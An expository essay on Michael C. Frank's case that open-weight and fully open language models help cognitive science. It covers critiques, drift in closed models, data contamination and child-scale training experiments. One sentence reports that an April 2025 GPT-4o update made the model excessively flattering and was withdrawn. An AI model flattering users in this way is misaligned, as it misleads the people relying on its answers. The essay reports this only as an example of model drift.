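# Michael C. Frank's case for openly accessible language models in cognitive science

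## Frank's argument that language models can serve as models of the mind

In "Openly accessible LLMs can help us to understand human cognition", a three-page commentary published in Nature Human Behaviour in 2023, the psychologist Michael C. Frank argues that psychologists can use large language models (LLMs) as scientific models of the human mind if they have open access to them. LLMs, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from very large amounts of text to predict the next word. Frank was joining a dispute, much older than ChatGPT, over what we can learn about people from a program that behaves like a person.

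Frank is a professor of psychology at Stanford University, where his lab studies how children learn language. He also works on open science, the effort to make data, materials and methods public so that others can check results. His lab's publication list includes a textbook that takes an open-science approach to experimental methods, and a study of eleven years of student attempts to replicate psychology experiments. It also lists three short pieces by Frank on language models from 2023. One is about how to evaluate them, one is about the gap between their training data and a child's experience, and the third is the commentary on access.

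### What an LLM is, and what access to one means

An LLM takes in text and outputs a probability for every word (strictly, every word-piece) that could come next. During training, a program feeds the network real text, measures how improbable the network made the word that actually came next, and adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to make that word slightly more probable. The usual measure is −log P(word | preceding words), which psycholinguists call surprisal. It is close to zero when the network gave the word a high probability and grows as the probability shrinks. After a very large number of adjustments, the weights hold whatever the network has learned about grammar, facts and style. Companies then usually train the network further, often on human ratings of its answers, to make it a helpful assistant.

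In a 2023 study, Eva Portelance, Frank and two colleagues had already used surprisal to predict the ages at which children learn particular words across five languages.

Language models differ in how much of them researchers can access. Users of a closed model, such as GPT-4, can send it text and get text back through a website or programming interface, but the owner withholds the weights and training data. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, such as one of Meta's Llama models, whether or not its training data are public. A fully open model, such as OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI, also comes with its training data and training code. "Openly accessible" could mean either open-weight or fully open, and which of these the argument requires depends on what a researcher wants to infer.

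### From cognitive models to language models

The argument starts from the idea of a cognitive model, which is a scientific artefact, such as a program or a set of equations, that researchers use to explain or predict how people think and behave. The MIT Encyclopedia of the Cognitive Sciences gives an older and stricter definition for programs that work with symbols, in which the program performs a task that people also perform and its behaviour serves as a set of predictions to compare with human data. Unlike a verbal theory, a running program can't stay vague. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025) argues that models make theories concrete, which yields testable predictions, removes ambiguities and sometimes reveals unexpected consequences.

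Frank had built models of this sort long before LLMs. One of them, from 2012 and with the Stanford cognitive scientist Noah Goodman, is a Bayesian model, meaning one that treats a person as weighing evidence by the rules of probability. Suppose a blue square, a blue circle and a green square lie on a table, and a speaker who has one of them in mind says "blue". The literal meaning leaves the two blue objects tied. The model has the listener reason by Bayes' rule:

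P(object | word) ∝ P(word | object) × P(object)

It also assumes that speakers favour informative words, so each word that fits an object gets a weight of one divided by the number of objects on the table that it fits. A speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle" (weight 1) or "blue" (weight 1/2), which gives "blue" a probability of 1/3. A speaker who meant the blue square could have said "blue" or "square" (weight 1/2 each), which gives "blue" a probability of 1/2. If both objects were equally likely to begin with, the listener should give the blue square a probability of (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 0.6. Psychologists can then ask people to bet on the answer and compare their bets with this prediction.

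Anyone can read all of that model and dispute any line of it. It is also tiny, and the modeller has to specify by hand which words fit which objects, because the model can't recognize objects or parse sentences.

Connectionist models, which are networks of simple units, can learn from examples but lack some of that legibility. The best known is a network that David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained in 1986 to turn English verbs into their past tenses. Like children, it first got common irregular verbs right and then went through a phase of making errors like "goed". Steven Pinker and Alan Prince later traced this phase to the training schedule, in which the network saw ten very common verbs, most of them irregular, and then 410 more, most of them regular. Pinker and Prince could find this out because Rumelhart and McClelland had described what they fed the network, which illustrates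 fairly well the point Frank made about access decades later.

Where do LLMs come in? Ong (2024), in *GPT-ology, Computational Models, Silicon Sampling*, treats them as the newest members of this family. Cognitive scientists have long drawn conclusions about people by comparing them with much simpler networks and rule-based systems, and the main change is the scale and ability of the models. Ong counts Frank among the researchers who want to use LLMs in this way, and separates their project from two others that run the very same experiments. Say that an LLM passes some test of reasoning. One researcher concludes that GPT-4 can do this kind of reasoning, which is a fact about a product. Another concludes that people in the same situation would probably answer likewise, and uses the LLM as a stand-in for participants. A researcher who takes the LLM as a cognitive model concludes something about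 learning, for example that exposure to the statistics of text is enough to produce the ability. (There are humbler uses too. Wulff and Mata (2025), in *Advancing Cognitive Science with LLMs*, consider LLMs as tools for pulling together the field's scattered knowledge, which doesn't require them to resemble a mind at all.)

The conclusion about learning is an existence proof. If a network with no built-in grammar acquires some piece of grammar from text, then at least one such learner can learn it that way, and nobody can argue that it must be innate on the grounds that no learner could pick it up. Ong's examples include work on whether a network trained only on language learns which events are more likely than others. In another example, Vong and colleagues trained a network on months of sound and video from a camera on one infant's head, and found evidence that it had learned to connect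 words with things.

Ong cautions that although a model's success shows that certain conditions are sufficient, its failure doesn't show that whatever it lacked is necessary, because a later model may succeed without it.

Researchers can also compare the errors that models and people make. GPT-3 rated "Linda is a feminist bank teller" as more probable than "Linda is a bank teller", which can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people make the same mistake. Researchers can also study the inside of the network. *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (2025) describes using LLMs as cognitive models as a shift from asking whether their output looks human to asking what researchers can learn about cognition from their internal workings.

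This argument depends on access, because a researcher who doesn't know what a model was trained on can't say what data was enough for an ability. In the Linda example, GPT-3 may have picked up a human-like way of judging probabilities from ordinary text, or its training data may have included the Linda problem itself, which appears in a great many textbooks and web pages. Only the first would be interesting, but the model's answer is the same in both cases. Ong cites Frank for the general point that, with a closed model, researchers lack the model and the data that could guide their inferences, so they can't examine the network's internal activity or look for trends in its training data. Later rounds of training make the source of a model's behavior even harder to identify. Ong notes that GPT models asked for sad first-person stories tend to add a happy ending, and that outsiders can't tell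 whether this came from the text or from the company's engineering.

Frank claims in his title that open models have a benefit. Nothing so far implies the stronger claim that closed models can't contribute to the science of the mind at all. An existence proof sometimes requires only rough knowledge of the training data. If researchers are certain that a closed model learned from text alone, its success at a task shows that text can be enough, but not how much text is needed or which text. The case for openness is easier to defend as a claim that researchers can infer more from open models than from closed ones.

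### Does matching human output make a model of the mind?

Access to an LLM is useful to cognitive scientists only if they can learn something about people from it, and many linguists and psychologists doubt that they can. *Why Large Language Models Are Poor Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (Katzir, 2023) responds to Steven Piantadosi, who went much further than Frank and proposed that LLMs are better theories of human language than the ones linguists have produced. Engineers built LLMs to be useful, and Katzir says that if they also revealed how people work, it would be like a new drone happening to solve an open problem about how birds fly.

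Katzir proposes a minimal test of whether an LLM, after training on as much language as a person receives, makes the same distinctions people do. The main example is a rule that the linguist John Ross described in 1967. English speakers accept "the film that Ann saw and that Tom reviewed", where both halves leave a gap for the film, but reject "the film that Ann saw and that Tom reviewed the book", where only the first half does. Every English-speaking child makes this distinction. In April 2023, GPT-4 preferred the bad sentence in such a pair, and Katzir and two colleagues had earlier found that four other LLMs also failed on the rule.

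Newer models may well get Katzir's sentences right, but Katzir had already discounted that. If a larger model learned the rule from still more text, that would only confirm that it learns differently from a child, who manages with far less. The reply is fair, but it means that no result from a commercial LLM could favour the view that LLMs resemble people. Failure would count against that view because the model has had more data than any child gets, and success wouldn't count for it, for the same reason. The test could count for or against the view only if somebody trained a model on a known, child-sized amount of language, so Katzir's objection leads to much the same request as Frank's.

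Katzir also argues that an LLM's errors always reflect missing knowledge, unlike people's. People who stumble over "The mouse the cat the dog chased bit died" often work it out with more time, which suggests that they know the rule but ran short of working memory. When Katzir told GPT-3.5 to think longer about a similar sentence, it did no better. This argument looks weaker now, because later models write out long reasoning before they answer, which often improves their answers. Jennifer Hu and Frank also reported in 2024 that demanding ways of posing a question hide abilities that smaller language models show when asked in easier ways. That gap is at least somewhat like the human one between knowledge and performance.

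The argument from the world's languages is stronger. No known language has a word "gleeb" such that "gleeb boys smoke" means that there are more boys than smokers, although the meaning is simple and the verb "outnumber" expresses it. Linguists attribute such gaps to biases in human learners. Katzir sees no reason to expect the same biases in an LLM, and the case for LLMs as cognitive models doesn't provide one.

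Centaur comes closest to being a model that matches people wherever the two are compared. A large team made it by fine-tuning a language model on more than ten million choices by some 60,000 participants in 160 psychology experiments, and it predicts the behaviour of new participants better than existing cognitive models do. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that Centaur agrees with people because its makers optimised it to do so, which makes the agreement poor evidence of a shared mechanism. The paper also points out that models without this special training align similarly well with human brain scans.

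Iris van Rooij and Olivia Guest, computational cognitive scientists at Radboud University in the Netherlands, generalise the complaint in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), where they argue that the field of AI has a history of mistaking artefacts for theories of cognition, or even for minds. In *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, a Radboud University news piece about the paper, Guest compares this to tide tables, which people used to predict the tides long before anyone understood what caused tides. Nobody would claim that the tables explain the tides. Van Rooij also holds that AI systems will never come close to human-level cognition. That claim is much more contestable, but Frank's argument doesn't need it to be false, because a model of the mind doesn't have to be a mind itself.

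### Informative without being a replica

Hardly anyone on Frank's side of the argument claims that LLMs work the way people do. *Beyond the limitations of any imaginable mechanism*, a 2023 commentary in the journal Behavioral and Brain Sciences, says they are "not detailed models of human linguistic processing" but still recommends them to psycholinguists as a practical tool and a point of comparison. Scientific models in general leave things out. Physicists learned a lot about gases by treating molecules as billiard balls. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* uses this stock example, and describes such models as representing a selected part or aspect of the world. A model's value depends on which aspect the modeller selects and whether the model is right about it.

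Both sides often put this in terms of David Marr's three levels of analysis: the computational level (what problem a system solves), the algorithmic level (what steps and representations it uses) and the implementational level (what physical parts carry them out). *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply to a set of critics, describes their main worry, that a match with human behaviour at the computational level doesn't by itself justify conclusions about the other two. One critic, Philip Resnik, imagines aliens who come to Earth, learn to produce language by reading all the text ever written, and have brains we can probe, and he asks how much they would tell us about ourselves. The reply responds under the heading "Sign us up for cognitive xenobiology!" and argues that the new networks can be informative even though engineers have moved away from the brain-inspired roots of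 connectionism.

The alien thought experiment shows what access adds, because it assumes that we can probe the aliens. They would be much less useful if they only answered letters. Trott makes a related case for LLMs as the psycholinguist's laboratory animal in *Should psycholinguists use LLMs as "model organisms"?* Researchers can use them to test how much of the structure of language a learner can get from statistics alone, and can identify what each unit does in response to a given input, which they can't do with a human brain. The second advantage requires access to the model's weights. A lab with the training data and code can also train the same network again from scratch on different sentences. Nobody can do that with a child, which is a reason to study models despite Katzir's joke that, with some hundred billion adjustable numbers in a model, one might as well study a living child.

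The tide-table analogy fits some uses of LLMs better than others. A tide table gives predictions but has no working parts to change, and an LLM behind a company's interface is similar. With an open LLM, a researcher can change the parts or the training text and see which abilities disappear. The results don't explain human thought, but people build explanations from this kind of evidence. Van Rooij and Guest themselves regard studying the scope and limits of computational models as a fruitful way for the two fields to work together, and Katzir says that others have fruitfully examined LLMs with the tools of cognitive science. Their objection is to treating the artefact as the theory.

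*Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) suggests a way around that disagreement. Some theories hold that people start learning language with few built-in assumptions specific to it. An LLM also starts with few, so it can stand in for such a theory, even though the two differ in important ways. If the LLM learns a rule, the theory gains some support, and if it fails, the theory's defenders need to explain why. This approach doesn't require believing that the brain is a transformer (the network design behind current LLMs).

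### How Frank and Goodman restate the premise

Frank returned to the premise with Goodman in *Cognitive modeling using artificial intelligence*, a 2025 article for the Annual Review of Psychology. They argue that current AI models are new in being stimulus-computable, meaning that they can operate over stimuli similar to the ones people get. The 2012 model of "blue" needed a modeller to translate the scene into symbols. A current model can take the sentence, and often the picture, directly, which removes a step where the modeller might build the answer into the input.

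Frank and Goodman then set two conditions for using such a model as a cognitive model. Its training data should be human-scale, meaning no more language than a person encounters while growing up, and researchers should evaluate it with careful experimental probes. The first condition largely answers Katzir's objection, since it removes the excess data that made any success uninformative. The second addresses the worry about surface agreement. Ong cites findings that LLMs change their answers when someone reverses the order of the options or trivially alters the problem, so a single correct answer means little. Developmental psychologists have long faced the same difficulty with infants, who can't explain what they understood, and in 2023 Frank had recommended borrowing their methods.

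Louise Connell and Dermot Lynott propose similar conditions in *What Can Language Models Tell Us About Human Cognition?* (2024), where they judge many popular language models to be cognitively implausible in several ways. They ask that models be trained on an amount of text that a person could encounter in a lifetime. They also ask that the learning mechanism be transparent and plausible for a human, a condition that isn't in Frank and Goodman's summary. An LLM trained by the standard method on as much text as a child encounters might therefore meet Frank and Goodman's conditions but not Connell and Lynott's.

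Frank was still discussing the amount of data LLMs need in March 2026, when he and the psychologist Gary Lupyan appeared on the podcast Many Minds (2026). They talked about the "data gap", meaning that LLMs often rival human abilities but need orders of magnitude more data to do so. They compared LLMs with BabyLMs, which learn from a more human amount of language, and discussed the limits of showing that something is learnable "in principle". An existence proof from trillions of words has these limits, since it shows that some learner could acquire grammar from text but provides little evidence about whether a three-year-old does.

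The restated premise also changes what a researcher needs access to. A company's flagship LLM isn't human-scale, even if its weights are published. To meet Frank and Goodman's first condition, someone has to train a new model on text whose size and contents are known. Published training code and a published corpus are more useful for this than the weights of a model already trained on most of the internet.

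## Why results from a closed model are hard to check

Frank was asking psychologists to share their work openly years before the 2023 commentary. In a 2018 social media thread, Frank wrote that science depends on the ability to verify claims. Scientists who report a finding owe others the means to check it, but if the finding is about a closed model, they can't share the model they tested.

### Checking in psychology

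Frank and seven co-authors teach this principle in *Experimentology* (2025), a textbook whose source code is public. In the chapter *Replication*, they call a finding reproducible if someone can get the same result by running the same analysis on the same data, and replicable if someone can get it by collecting new data with the same methods.

Even the easier check, recomputing published numbers from the original data, often fails. Frank and colleagues tried it on some of the numbers in 60 articles with usable shared data from two journals, which typically took five to ten hours per article. They could reproduce all the numbers they checked for only about a third of the articles without the original authors' help, and for 62% with it. None of the mismatches they found seriously undermined an article's conclusions, but nobody could have known that without the data.

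Replication is harder still. In Frank's ten-week graduate methods course at Stanford, each student picks a published experiment, registers a plan, collects new data (nearly always online) and compares the result with the original. Boyce, Mathur and Frank (2023) used these projects to ask how often a graduate student can repeat a published result well enough to build on it. In *Eleven years of student replication projects*, they analysed 176 projects from 2011 to 2022 and put the success rate at 49%. Where they could compare standardized effect sizes, the median fell from 0.61 in the originals to 0.28 in the replications. The students chose studies that interested them and often had small budgets, so these results don't mean that half of psychology is false.

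Frank's work on children's vocabulary began with a different problem. The data existed, but hardly anyone could get at them. Research groups around the world had asked parents to fill in standard questionnaires about the words their young children knew. According to Stanford Magazine's *What the Kids Are Saying These Days* (2020), many of the results were in filing cabinets or spreadsheets when Frank began asking for them in 2015. The resulting database, Wordbank, covered 82,977 children by March 2020, and anyone could download the data and the analysis code. Wordbank (2024) has since passed 100,000 completed questionnaires.

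Frank's group numbers and keeps the versions of its databases, which change all the time. Wordbank's maintainers announced in 2022 that they would keep snapshots, so that researchers could go back to the data as they stood when someone else analysed them. The group also runs Peekbank, a database of eye-tracking studies of how children recognise words. While revising *Continuous developmental changes in word recognition and language learning across early childhood*, Frank and colleagues moved to Peekbank release 2026.1, explained what was new in it, and reported that their numerical results had shifted slightly. Companies seldom give users of a closed model that much information about an update.

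### What can change between two tests of the same model

Suppose a psychologist publishes a study of how ChatGPT reasons, along with every answer it gave. The study is reproducible in the textbook's sense, because anyone can repeat the analysis of those answers. But replicating it requires asking ChatGPT the questions again, and several things may have changed since the original study.

The most obvious problem is that the model itself can change. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) note that OpenAI updates ChatGPT regularly and, at least in the past, didn't always announce the changes. The name "GPT-4o" covered three versions, from May, August and November 2024, and a researcher who asked for GPT-4o without a date could get a different one after each release. A paper that gives only the model's name may therefore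 not identify which version the researchers tested.

Companies also usually put a system prompt, a set of standing instructions about how the model should behave, before the text that a user types. Most keep these instructions secret, and Michaelov and colleagues name Claude as one of the few chat systems whose provider publishes any part of them. Because LLMs are so sensitive to wording, a company can change the outcome of an experiment by rewriting instructions that the experimenter never sees.

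Other software may also affect a closed model's answer. A filter can block or alter it, and the service may search the web, use a calculator or draw on the user's earlier conversations. This complicates the existence proofs that make LLMs interesting to cognitive scientists. If a chat system does arithmetic correctly, the network may have learned only to pass the problem to a calculator, so the result doesn't show that a network can learn arithmetic from text.

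Answers to the same question can also vary by chance, because the system usually picks each word at random, according to the network's probabilities. Researchers who run a model on their own computers can largely control this by fixing the random seed, the number from which a program generates its "random" choices. Some companies let users adjust how the system picks words, but Michaelov and colleagues found that none of the main providers offered fully deterministic output.

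Finally, the company may retire the model. This is reasonable, since running an old model costs money and ties up hardware that could serve a newer one. But outsiders can then no longer replicate any study of that model, however carefully the paper describes its methods.

### The prime-number test

The best-known demonstration of drift, a change in behaviour between versions of a model, is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, July 2023). Chen and colleagues compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI was then offering at the same time. One of their four tasks consisted of 500 questions of the form "Is 17077 a prime number?", with an instruction to reason step by step.

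| Model | Correct in March 2023 | Correct in June 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 7.4% | 86.8% |

GPT-4 seemed to have lost an ability in three months, while GPT-3.5 seemed to have gained it. GPT-4's average answer also shrank from 821 characters to about four, because the June version did not follow the instruction to reason and mostly just answered "No". Chen and colleagues suggested that this caused its poor results. Many readers took their paper as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse, as users had complained for months.

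Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, noticed that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so the right answer was always yes. For *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), they gave the same four models 500 composite numbers. Each was the product of two primes, with no factor below 30, so that a model couldn't tell the answer from the last digit. The March version of GPT-4 called nearly all of these numbers prime, and the June version called nearly all of them composite. GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite way.

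A little algebra shows how this produces the scores. Suppose a model pays no attention to the number and says "prime" with probability b. If a share π of the test numbers are prime, its expected accuracy is

accuracy = π × b + (1 − π) × (1 − b)

When every number in a test is prime, the accuracy of a model that can't recognise primes is the percentage of the time it says "prime". If that percentage falls from 97.6% to 2.4%, the model gets exactly GPT-4's two scores. When half the numbers are prime, its accuracy is 50% however often it says "prime", and the supposed collapse disappears. Psychologists call this problem response bias, and it is why a memory test includes words that weren't on the list participants studied.

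The written reasoning didn't help much either. In one answer, the March version of GPT-4 listed the primes it needed to test as divisors of 19,997, then declared that none divided it, without doing any of the divisions. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that all four models were equally bad at the task and were guessing according to habits picked up in fine-tuning, the cheaper later training that companies repeat often. They argued that the abilities a model gets from its main round of training should change much less, and nothing in the paper showed that those had declined.

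Similarly, on the paper's programming task, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran as submitted fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code. In the paper's August revision, which removed those marks, about 70% of the June version's answers ran, compared with about 50% of the March version's.

So the most alarming reading of the paper was wrong. The correction does little to defend closed models, though, because GPT-4's usual answer to a simple question still reversed within three months while the model's name stayed the same. A psychologist who had published a study in the spring of GPT-4's bias towards saying yes would have seen the opposite result in the summer. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren't convinced* (2023), doubted that GPT-4 had got worse but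 still complained that it changed in "completely undocumented and mysterious ways every few months". Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that OpenAI acknowledged that July that performance on some tasks might get worse even as most measures improved.

Narayanan and Kapoor could make their correction only because Chen and colleagues had published their questions and answers and OpenAI was still running both versions of each model. OpenAI has since withdrawn both versions of GPT-3.5. If someone had found the flaw in the test this year, nobody outside OpenAI could have checked the result by giving those models the composite numbers.

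These scores come from older models and don't show how well current ones recognise primes. Models have continued to drift since 2023. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model excessively flattering. A study of how chatbots respond to people's opinions could have produced different results before and after that update. Michaelov and colleagues cite 2025 work by Hackenburg and colleagues as evidence that versions of the "same" model still differ widely.

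### Chat models as "non-human subjects"

In a thread on 4 April 2023, Frank proposed that psychologists who test chat models treat them as "non-human subjects" and apply the ordinary rules of experimental psychology. He said they should collect many answers to the same question, use many items, vary the wording of the prompt, choose a valid measure and include a control condition.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly reduces the effect of chance. If a model answers yes to a question 70% of the time, two researchers who each ask it once will disagree 42% of the time. If each asks 100 times, both will almost certainly get yes between 55% and 85% of the time and agree that the model leans towards yes. But a hundred answers to the Linda problem may still reflect some peculiarity of that problem. The student replications give an idea of how much this matters with people. Studies with a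 single item per condition had an average success score of 0.36, against 0.59 for studies with several, although the two groups also differed in other ways.

Varying the prompt shows whether a result depends on one choice of words. In an October 2023 talk, Narayanan and Kapoor listed prompt sensitivity first among three hard problems in evaluating LLMs. The second was construct validity, or whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. The prime-number test had plenty of items but weak construct validity, because its score mostly reflected whether the model tended to say yes or no, not how well it did arithmetic. It also lacked a control condition, namely composite numbers. Frank had recommended using a control condition three months before the paper came out.

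These rules would improve most studies of closed models, but they work much less well against hidden features of the system. The reason is a distinction that Frank and colleagues draw in their textbook between random error and systematic bias. Averaging over many answers reduces random error, but it does not remove the bias from a secret system prompt that makes a model more cautious, because the prompt affects every answer.

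A control condition helps more here. If the same hidden prompt applies to the questions about primes and composites, it can't easily explain a difference between them, though it could still affect one kind of question more than the other. So a comparison between two conditions in one model is easier to trust than the model's absolute score, or a comparison between two companies' models with different hidden prompts.

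Once a company withdraws a closed model, a second lab can't test it, however careful the original study was. Psychologists can replicate an ordinary experiment without retesting the same people, because the original claim was about a population and they can draw new participants from roughly the same one. Claims about a closed model are often about that one system. Research on a single case can still be valuable, and psychologists learned a great deal about memory from the amnesic patient Henry Molaison, who died in 2008 and can't be retested either. Other researchers can check a broader claim, such as that networks trained on text tend to make the Linda error, on other models, so it can survive the loss of any one of them. But if they don't find the error elsewhere, they can't check whether the first model really made it.

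### What companies offer

OpenAI and other companies sell access to dated snapshots of their models, so a researcher can name a fixed version instead of using whatever the chat website provides that day. In 2023 OpenAI kept its snapshots available for only a few months, less time than many psychology papers spend in peer review. OpenAI and Anthropic also announce retirement dates in advance. With enough notice, a lab can finish a study or run extra controls, but the notice doesn't help a reader who finds a flaw two years later.

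In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It could therefore run a retired model again, but outside researchers would still need Anthropic to give them access.

Michaelov and colleagues argue that a provider could largely solve the problem of changing versions by letting users choose an exact version, committing to keep it available for a reasonable period, and giving them grounds to trust that it had done both. In March 2026 they knew of no provider that did all this. None of it requires publishing the weights, so the need for replication is an argument for stable access and only indirectly for open models. Trust is the hard part to establish, because a user who sees only text can't easily tell whether the company has changed something else in the system. Researchers who have downloaded a model can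 keep their own copy and, where the licence allows, share it with anyone who doubts their results. They should also record the hardware and software they used, because the same weights can give somewhat different answers on different machines.

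## What known training data and open weights let researchers test

Open models make studies easier to repeat and also allow experiments that are impossible through a chat window. Researchers can search a model's training text, train the same network on different text, or change the network's internal state during a task to see whether the answer changes.

### Did the model memorise the test?

Suppose a model reads a story in which John puts a book in a box and leaves the room, and Mary then moves the book to a basket. The story ends with "John comes back and looks for the book in the", and the right next word is "box", because John doesn't know Mary moved the book. Psychologists call this a false-belief task, and since the 1980s they have used it to test whether children can keep track of what someone else wrongly believes.

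A model that answers "box" may have tracked John's belief in some way, or, as with the Linda problem, it may have memorised the answer from published examples. Contamination means that a model's training data includes test items or close copies of them. The model could also be relying on a surface cue, for example by naming whichever place the story mentions first.

Researchers with only chat access usually deal with contamination by writing new stories. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Michal Kosinski had an assistant who didn't know the hypothesis write forty of them, and GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. New wording makes rote recall unlikely, but the new stories may share a cue with the old ones. Tomer Ullman looked for such cues by altering the classic stories. In one, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and forms a false belief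 about what is inside. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn, and GPT-3.5 often still answered as if the label had fooled them. Newer models may well get this right, but Ullman's alterations have been public since 2023 and could be in their training data.

| Explanation of the answer "box" | With chat access | With the weights | With the training data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
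| Memorised story | New stories make it unlikely but can't exclude close copies | A suspiciously high probability for the exact published wording is a warning sign | A search finds exact copies and many close ones |
| Surface cue | Altered stories expose the cues a researcher thinks of | Probabilities reveal weak biases, and interventions show which internal states matter | Researchers can count how often the cue goes with the answer, or remove it and retrain |
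| Tracking of John's belief | Failure on new stories counts against it, though a confusing question can also cause failure | Interventions can test for it directly | Retraining shows what kind of text it depends on |

None of the entries in the table is proof. A search of the training data, for example, can miss a paraphrase or a translation. Such a search still provides the only direct evidence about contamination, and only the owner of a closed model can run one on it.

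Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, ran the task on 41 open-weight models. They used 192 short passages, made from 12 scenarios with 16 versions each. In half of the passages John sees the move, so the right answer is "basket". The versions also vary which place comes first and which comes last, so a model that always names the first place scores exactly 50%. For each passage Trott and colleagues computed

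log P(box) − log P(basket)

and checked whether this number was higher when John hadn't seen the move. It reliably was in 14 of the 41 models. The best models got 74.5% of the passages right, against 82.7% for 613 human participants and 56.4% for the average model. No model's probabilities fully accounted for the effect of John's knowledge on people's answers.

Testing so many models also let Trott and colleagues compare the human effect with a range of model effects. Both people and models leaned further towards "box" when the passage ended with "John thinks the book is in the" than when it ended with "John looks for the book in the". The size of this effect in people was close to the middle of the models' range. The statistics of text could therefore explain the effect in people, but they didn't make these models as sensitive as people to what John knows. Trott and colleagues acknowledge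 that the strongest commercial models might do better, but they left them out because hidden prompts and tools would make it unclear what had produced the answers.

The passages came from a 2023 study and were new at the time, but several of the models are newer. Pythia's training text ends in 2020, so it can't include them. The top scorers were versions of OLMo 2 with 13 billion weights, and anyone can search OLMo 2's training text for the passages. Outsiders can't search the training text of Llama 3 or Gemma 2, even though they can download the weights.

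### How much more language a model gets than a child

If the question is what a person could learn from language, the total amount of training data matters as well as contamination by particular sentences. Frank's 2023 paper *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* estimates how much language people get. A child who hears a lot of speech hears up to about a million words a month, or 60 million by age five. A child who hears little gets perhaps a tenth of that. Someone who reads two or three books a week may reach 400 million words by age 20.

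GPT-3 was trained on about 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). If we count each token as a word, which somewhat overstates the gap, that is about 8,000 times as much language as the first five-year-old has heard, 80,000 times as much as the second, and over 1,000 times as much as the well-read adult. Later models were trained on trillions of tokens. In a 2025 talk, *Bridging the data gap between children and AI models*, Frank put the gap at three to four orders of magnitude or more, and sometimes as much as six.

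Frank offered three explanations for the gap between children and LLMs, which could all be partly true. Evolution may have given children a head start, such as some built-in understanding of objects and other people. Children also see, touch and smell the things that people around them talk about. And much of what they hear is simplified speech from adults who respond to them, whereas an LLM learns from text it had no part in producing. Frank added that some of the gap may come from giving models harder tests than children get.

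### Training a model on what children hear

Part of the third explanation is easy to test. If speech to children is especially good for learning a language, a network trained on it should do better than the same network trained on an equal amount of other data. Researchers call this design controlled rearing, by analogy with raising animals in controlled surroundings.

*Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?* (Feng, Goodman and Frank, 2024) compared five collections of text, each about 29 million words long, as training data. CHILDES is an archive of transcribed conversations with children, mostly aged 2 to 5. TinyDialogues consists of conversations that GPT-4 wrote for imaginary children aged 2, 5, 10 and 15. The other three were Wikipedia articles, film and television subtitles, and a mixture of sources from the BabyLM competition. Feng and colleagues trained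 two kinds of network from scratch on each collection. GPT-2 predicts the next word, and RoBERTa fills in missing words using the text on both sides.

They then gave each network two tests. The first, a grammar test called Zorro, uses pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one ungrammatical. The network passes an item if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. The second test measures how well the network's internal representations of words match people's ratings of word similarity, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match.

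| Training text | GPT-2 grammar | GPT-2 word similarity | RoBERTa grammar | RoBERTa word similarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CHILDES | 78.3% | 0.24 | 58.4% | 0.14 |
| TinyDialogues | 78.5% | 0.42 | 78.5% | 0.27 |
| Wikipedia | 78.2% | 0.32 | 60.8% | 0.34 |
| Subtitles | 81.0% | 0.38 | 62.6% | 0.20 |
| BabyLM mixture | 82.9% | 0.42 | 59.4% | 0.30 |

Training on real speech to children gave the lowest score, or close to it, in every column. Presenting the conversations in order of the children's age didn't help either. GPT-2 scored 75.6% on grammar when it started with the youngest children, 77.6% in reverse order and 76.9% in random order. Shuffling the sentences within each conversation hurt performance somewhat, so the network was learning something from the way one remark follows another.

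Feng and colleagues took this to support the view that children learn efficiently because of how they learn, rather than because they get better data. I think that is the more likely reading, but the experiment tests it only for these models. The ranking of the texts changes a lot between GPT-2 and RoBERTa, so how good a text is for learning depends partly on the learner. The transcripts also leave out everything the children could see, and a network can't ask questions back, so speech to a child might still be excellent material for a learner who can do both.

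### Models of single households

Frank's lab has since moved from a general archive to recordings from individual homes. In the BabyView project, young children wear a head-mounted camera, and software transcribes the speech. In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) trained a separate model on the transcripts from each of 20 English-speaking families, and others on mixtures of their transcripts. GPT-2 averaged 55% on the grammar test when trained on one family's speech and 67% when trained on all 2.8 million tokens. On a test of everyday knowledge about the world, it scored 50%, which is chance, in both cases.

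They also tested whether children learned words later when the models predicted those words poorly, which is measured as high surprisal. The two were somewhat related, but word frequency predicted the age at which children learned a word at least as well as any model's surprisal did. This is disappointing for anyone who hopes to use these networks as models of vocabulary learning.

In October 2026, Feng and Frank reported a more tightly controlled comparison in *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*. They trained 144 small models on samples of 100,000 words, each from one of 16 children's homes, and tested every model on new speech from all 16. The models did better on speech from their own household by 0.77 bits per word, giving its words about 1.7 times the probability on average. This advantage appeared for all 16 children and was still detectable in recordings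 made six to twelve months later.

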